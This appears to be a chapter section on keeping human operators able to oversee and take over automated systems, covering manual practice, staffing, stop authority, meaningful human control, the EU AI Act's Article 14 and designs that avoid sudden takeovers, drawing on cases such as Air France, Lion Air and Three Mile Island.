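A gradual handover gives the new operator time to understand the situation before becoming responsible for it. Bainbridge's plant operators arranged this for themselves by coming in 15 to 30 minutes early. Paying for that overlap in every eight-hour shift would add 3% to 6% to an employer's paid hours. The evidence that gradual handovers prevent failures comes mostly from such habits and from accidents after abrupt handovers, not from trials. A gradual handover is also possible only while the automation can still do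 part of the job. The Air France autopilot could not hand over gradually once it had lost its speed readings.

Operators can also regularly do the job by hand while nothing is wrong. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a version of this in a simulated cockpit. For three half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

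One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The task stayed automated throughout for everyone else. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

The benefit is encouraging because it took only ten minutes of manual work. But the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so the results do not show whether the effect would last through a shift or a week, or why the manual work helped. It might have refreshed people's knowledge of the engine display, reminded them that the task mattered, or just broken the monotony.

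*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies, including this one, as evidence that moving tasks between people and machines can improve performance and awareness, reduce workload or preserve skills. It argues that too little work can be as dangerous as too much. This supports moving tasks in general, but not every way of deciding when to move them. Giving extra work to someone who is monitoring badly could make things worse if they are already overloaded, and an unexpected transfer could be an automation surprise. Transferring tasks at a fixed time in each shift avoids the surprise.

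Manual work also does harm if people do the job worse than the machine. Suppose a plant has ten faults a month, and half an hour of manual control in each of three daily shifts raises the catch rate from 80% to 90%. The plant then has one fewer visible failure a month, in exchange for about 45 hours of manual control. This is worthwhile only if those hours cause less than one extra failure of similar seriousness.

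Other ways of keeping operators attentive are less promising. Bainbridge noted that managers often require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. Making the computer fail more often on purpose would keep people watching, but they would stop trusting it. At one plant Bainbridge knew, managers had to be present on night shifts because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators may have done this out of boredom, but it also gave them practice that their employer's rules denied them.

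Where hands-on work is too dangerous, operators can practise in a simulator. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach how a plant normally behaves, but training fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic, expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers should also teach general ways of working out what is wrong, using rare faults that the trainees don't know about. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation.

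Simulator practice would probably have helped the Air France co-pilots, who had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. It could not have prepared the Lion Air crews for MCAS, because Boeing had not told airlines that the system existed. Failure drills such as Google's can reveal some gaps in training.

### Staff, repairs and permission to stop

Even skilled operators cannot help if too many requests arrive at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. Having more people on duty would help, but it is very expensive if surges are rare. Suppose a control room needs ten people on ordinary days and 40 during surges that total 20 hours a year. Keeping the extra 30 on duty all year would take about 263,000 paid hours, but only 600 of those hours would fall during surges.

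Most organisations will therefore have to borrow people from other jobs, let some work wait, or reduce the number of requests. Borrowed staff need current training and working access to the system, and they must not be busy with the same emergency. The time budget also includes the time they take to arrive. If they need 20 minutes and a queue becomes dangerous after five, the system has to keep the queue safe without them for the remaining 15.

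Fixing the causes of repeated faults leaves people more time to handle new ones. A log of interventions helps only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it. Nurses who fetch missing linen from another ward, for example, have little time to get the supply changed unless the hospital pays for that time. A simple rule might be that when staff make the same correction five times in a month, a named person outside the shift gets paid time to find the cause.

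Three Mile Island shows the danger of leaving a known fault in place. Elish reports that a blocked pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but the plant's managers chose not to shut down the reactor. A better log would not have helped much, because the managers already knew about the problem. Repairs also carry risks. Maintenance workers set off the accident by trying to clear the pipe while the plant was running.

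Someone who sees danger also needs to be able to stop the system without being punished for a false alarm. Suppose a stop costs $20,000 and the accident it might prevent would cost $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. An operator who stops the system whenever the chance is 1% makes the right decision every time, even though about 99 of every 100 stops will prove unnecessary. If managers reprimand operators for unnecessary stops, operators will learn to wait too long.

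Managers should judge an operator's decision to stop a system by what the operator knew at the time. This protects operators who stop too often as well as those who are right to stop, so the organisation has to budget for some unnecessary stops. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, and operators need to know when it is. The evidence for this practice comes mainly from accidents, because it is hard to run a controlled trial of how fear of managers affects operators' decisions.

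### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* means control by people who have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. The phrase became common in debates about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners supported the principle without agreeing on what it required, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

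They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real control. Someone who can affect the outcome may still be too overloaded to respond well, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Holding such people legally responsible would be unfair, and prosecutors might find it hard to prove their case.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone too afraid of open spaces to go outside and help an injured stranger may recognise a good reason to go, but their behaviour does not respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people and machines together as one process and set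 two necessary conditions for control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour should change accordingly. A program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies illustrates the problem. Its record looked perfect, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

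The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or could understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Uber's test car in Tempe did badly on both. One obviously relevant reason was to avoid hitting people, including those who cross where they should not. The car would have driven on if the road had been empty, and the software still did not brake hard with a pedestrian in front of it. The operator also counts as part of the system, so whether the system tracked this reason depended on one person watching the road continuously.

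Whether Uber's arrangement met the tracing condition is less clear. Uber's developers knew the limits of the braking software, but the design left emergencies to the operator, who was responsible for watching the road but may not have understood those limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar problem with weapons, where programmers know a machine's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. Unless somebody at Uber both knew the software's limits and felt responsible for its use, the arrangement failed the condition.

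The account leaves open which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the person in the tracing condition to be able to prevent harm, but the condition as worded requires only understanding. A company could meet it with a well-informed engineer who had no power to change the design. They also acknowledge that control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can be fully in control of it.

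Their most useful conclusion for designers is that people do not have to exercise control at the last moment. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane. People then control the car through the design of the road, even though nobody is ready to take the wheel.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

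- understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Two checkers who each independently catch 80% of false matches will together catch 96%, but the second may add very little if both work from the same blurred photograph.

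None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reports that the rules for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. No enforcement record therefore exists to show what "effectively" means in practice.

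Article 14 covers information and the power to override, but it sets no minimum time for a takeover. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if people have 10 seconds to do something that takes 22. The article would be clearer if it required developers to measure how much time people have to take over and how much they need.

The AI Act's treatment of automation bias is also weak. Knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it, especially when someone has other work to do. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer can give a reviewer a well-designed screen but so many cases that the reviewer has to accept most of the computer's answers. The Act does require organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with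 competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide.

Green (2021) makes a broader criticism, based on a survey of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance and help justify the use of flawed algorithms. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause. In 2025 the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* quoted Green as saying that overseers work on tight schedules with many cases to review.

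Michigan's fraud cases fit this criticism. The agency later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings in which staff had taken part. A right to override findings would not have helped an examiner who could not see that the wage data were wrong.

But "unable" is too strong as a general description. The users of Anthropic's programming agent who approved almost every small request were much more selective about its plans. Whether oversight works depends heavily on conditions that an agency can check in advance. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can do 40 a day, and the agency needs five times as many reviewers or a way of choosing which cases to check.

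Green proposes something similar on a larger scale. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This would be slow, and an agency could still present only favorable evidence. For decisions such as accusing people of fraud, the delay would probably be worth it.

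Oversight rules can also make someone convenient to blame. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error, although the control room had given its operators misleading information.

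Elish also applies the idea to self-driving cars and opens with the Tempe crash, after which the operator faced possible criminal charges. The idea only partly fits that case, because the operator would have had enough control if she had been watching the road. It is a useful warning against ending an investigation at the last person involved, but that person may still deserve some of the blame.

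These criticisms are better reasons to strengthen oversight rules than to abolish them. Green does not think simply removing human oversight would solve the problem. Without a legal duty, a developer can save money by leaving out the override, and an employee who asks for more time or information has weaker grounds for the request. In Michigan, giving fraud decisions back to trained staff at least ended automatic accusations. Still, the rules can encourage complacency. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one practitioner complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

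### Designing without a sudden takeover

Some designers would solve the problem by never relying on a sudden human takeover. Bainbridge accepted this for processes that can become dangerous within seconds and without warning, which need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the process.

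When failures are slower, people can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. The best way to keep people able to intervene therefore depends on how quickly a failure causes harm and whether the system can stop safely.

| Time before serious harm | If the system can stop safely | If it has to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | It stops automatically, and people find the cause afterwards | It stabilises itself automatically, or nobody should build it |
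| A few minutes | It stops automatically if this is cheap, or an operator stops it | An operator uses a practised response to gain time, with automatic help if there are too many steps |
| Hours or days | People investigate and have authority to stop it | People diagnose the fault, call in others and repair it |

Three Mile Island supports the case for automatic responses. A journalist who had covered the accident said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not turned off the pumps. But automatic responses can also be wrong. MCAS pushed the Lion Air aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and the crew of flight 043 survived because they could turn off the electric trim. So where there is time to act, people should be able to override an automatic response, and they need instruments that show whether it is wrong.

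An automatic stop also has to be safe for everyone else, and Waymo's stops were not when its cars blocked streets in San Francisco. Designers who rely on automatic stops should test what happens when the whole fleet stops.

A system can sometimes give people time by doing very little. On the Air France flight, the speed readings returned after about a minute. An automatic function that held the nose and engine power steady until then could have let the crew compare their instruments before anyone had to fly by hand.
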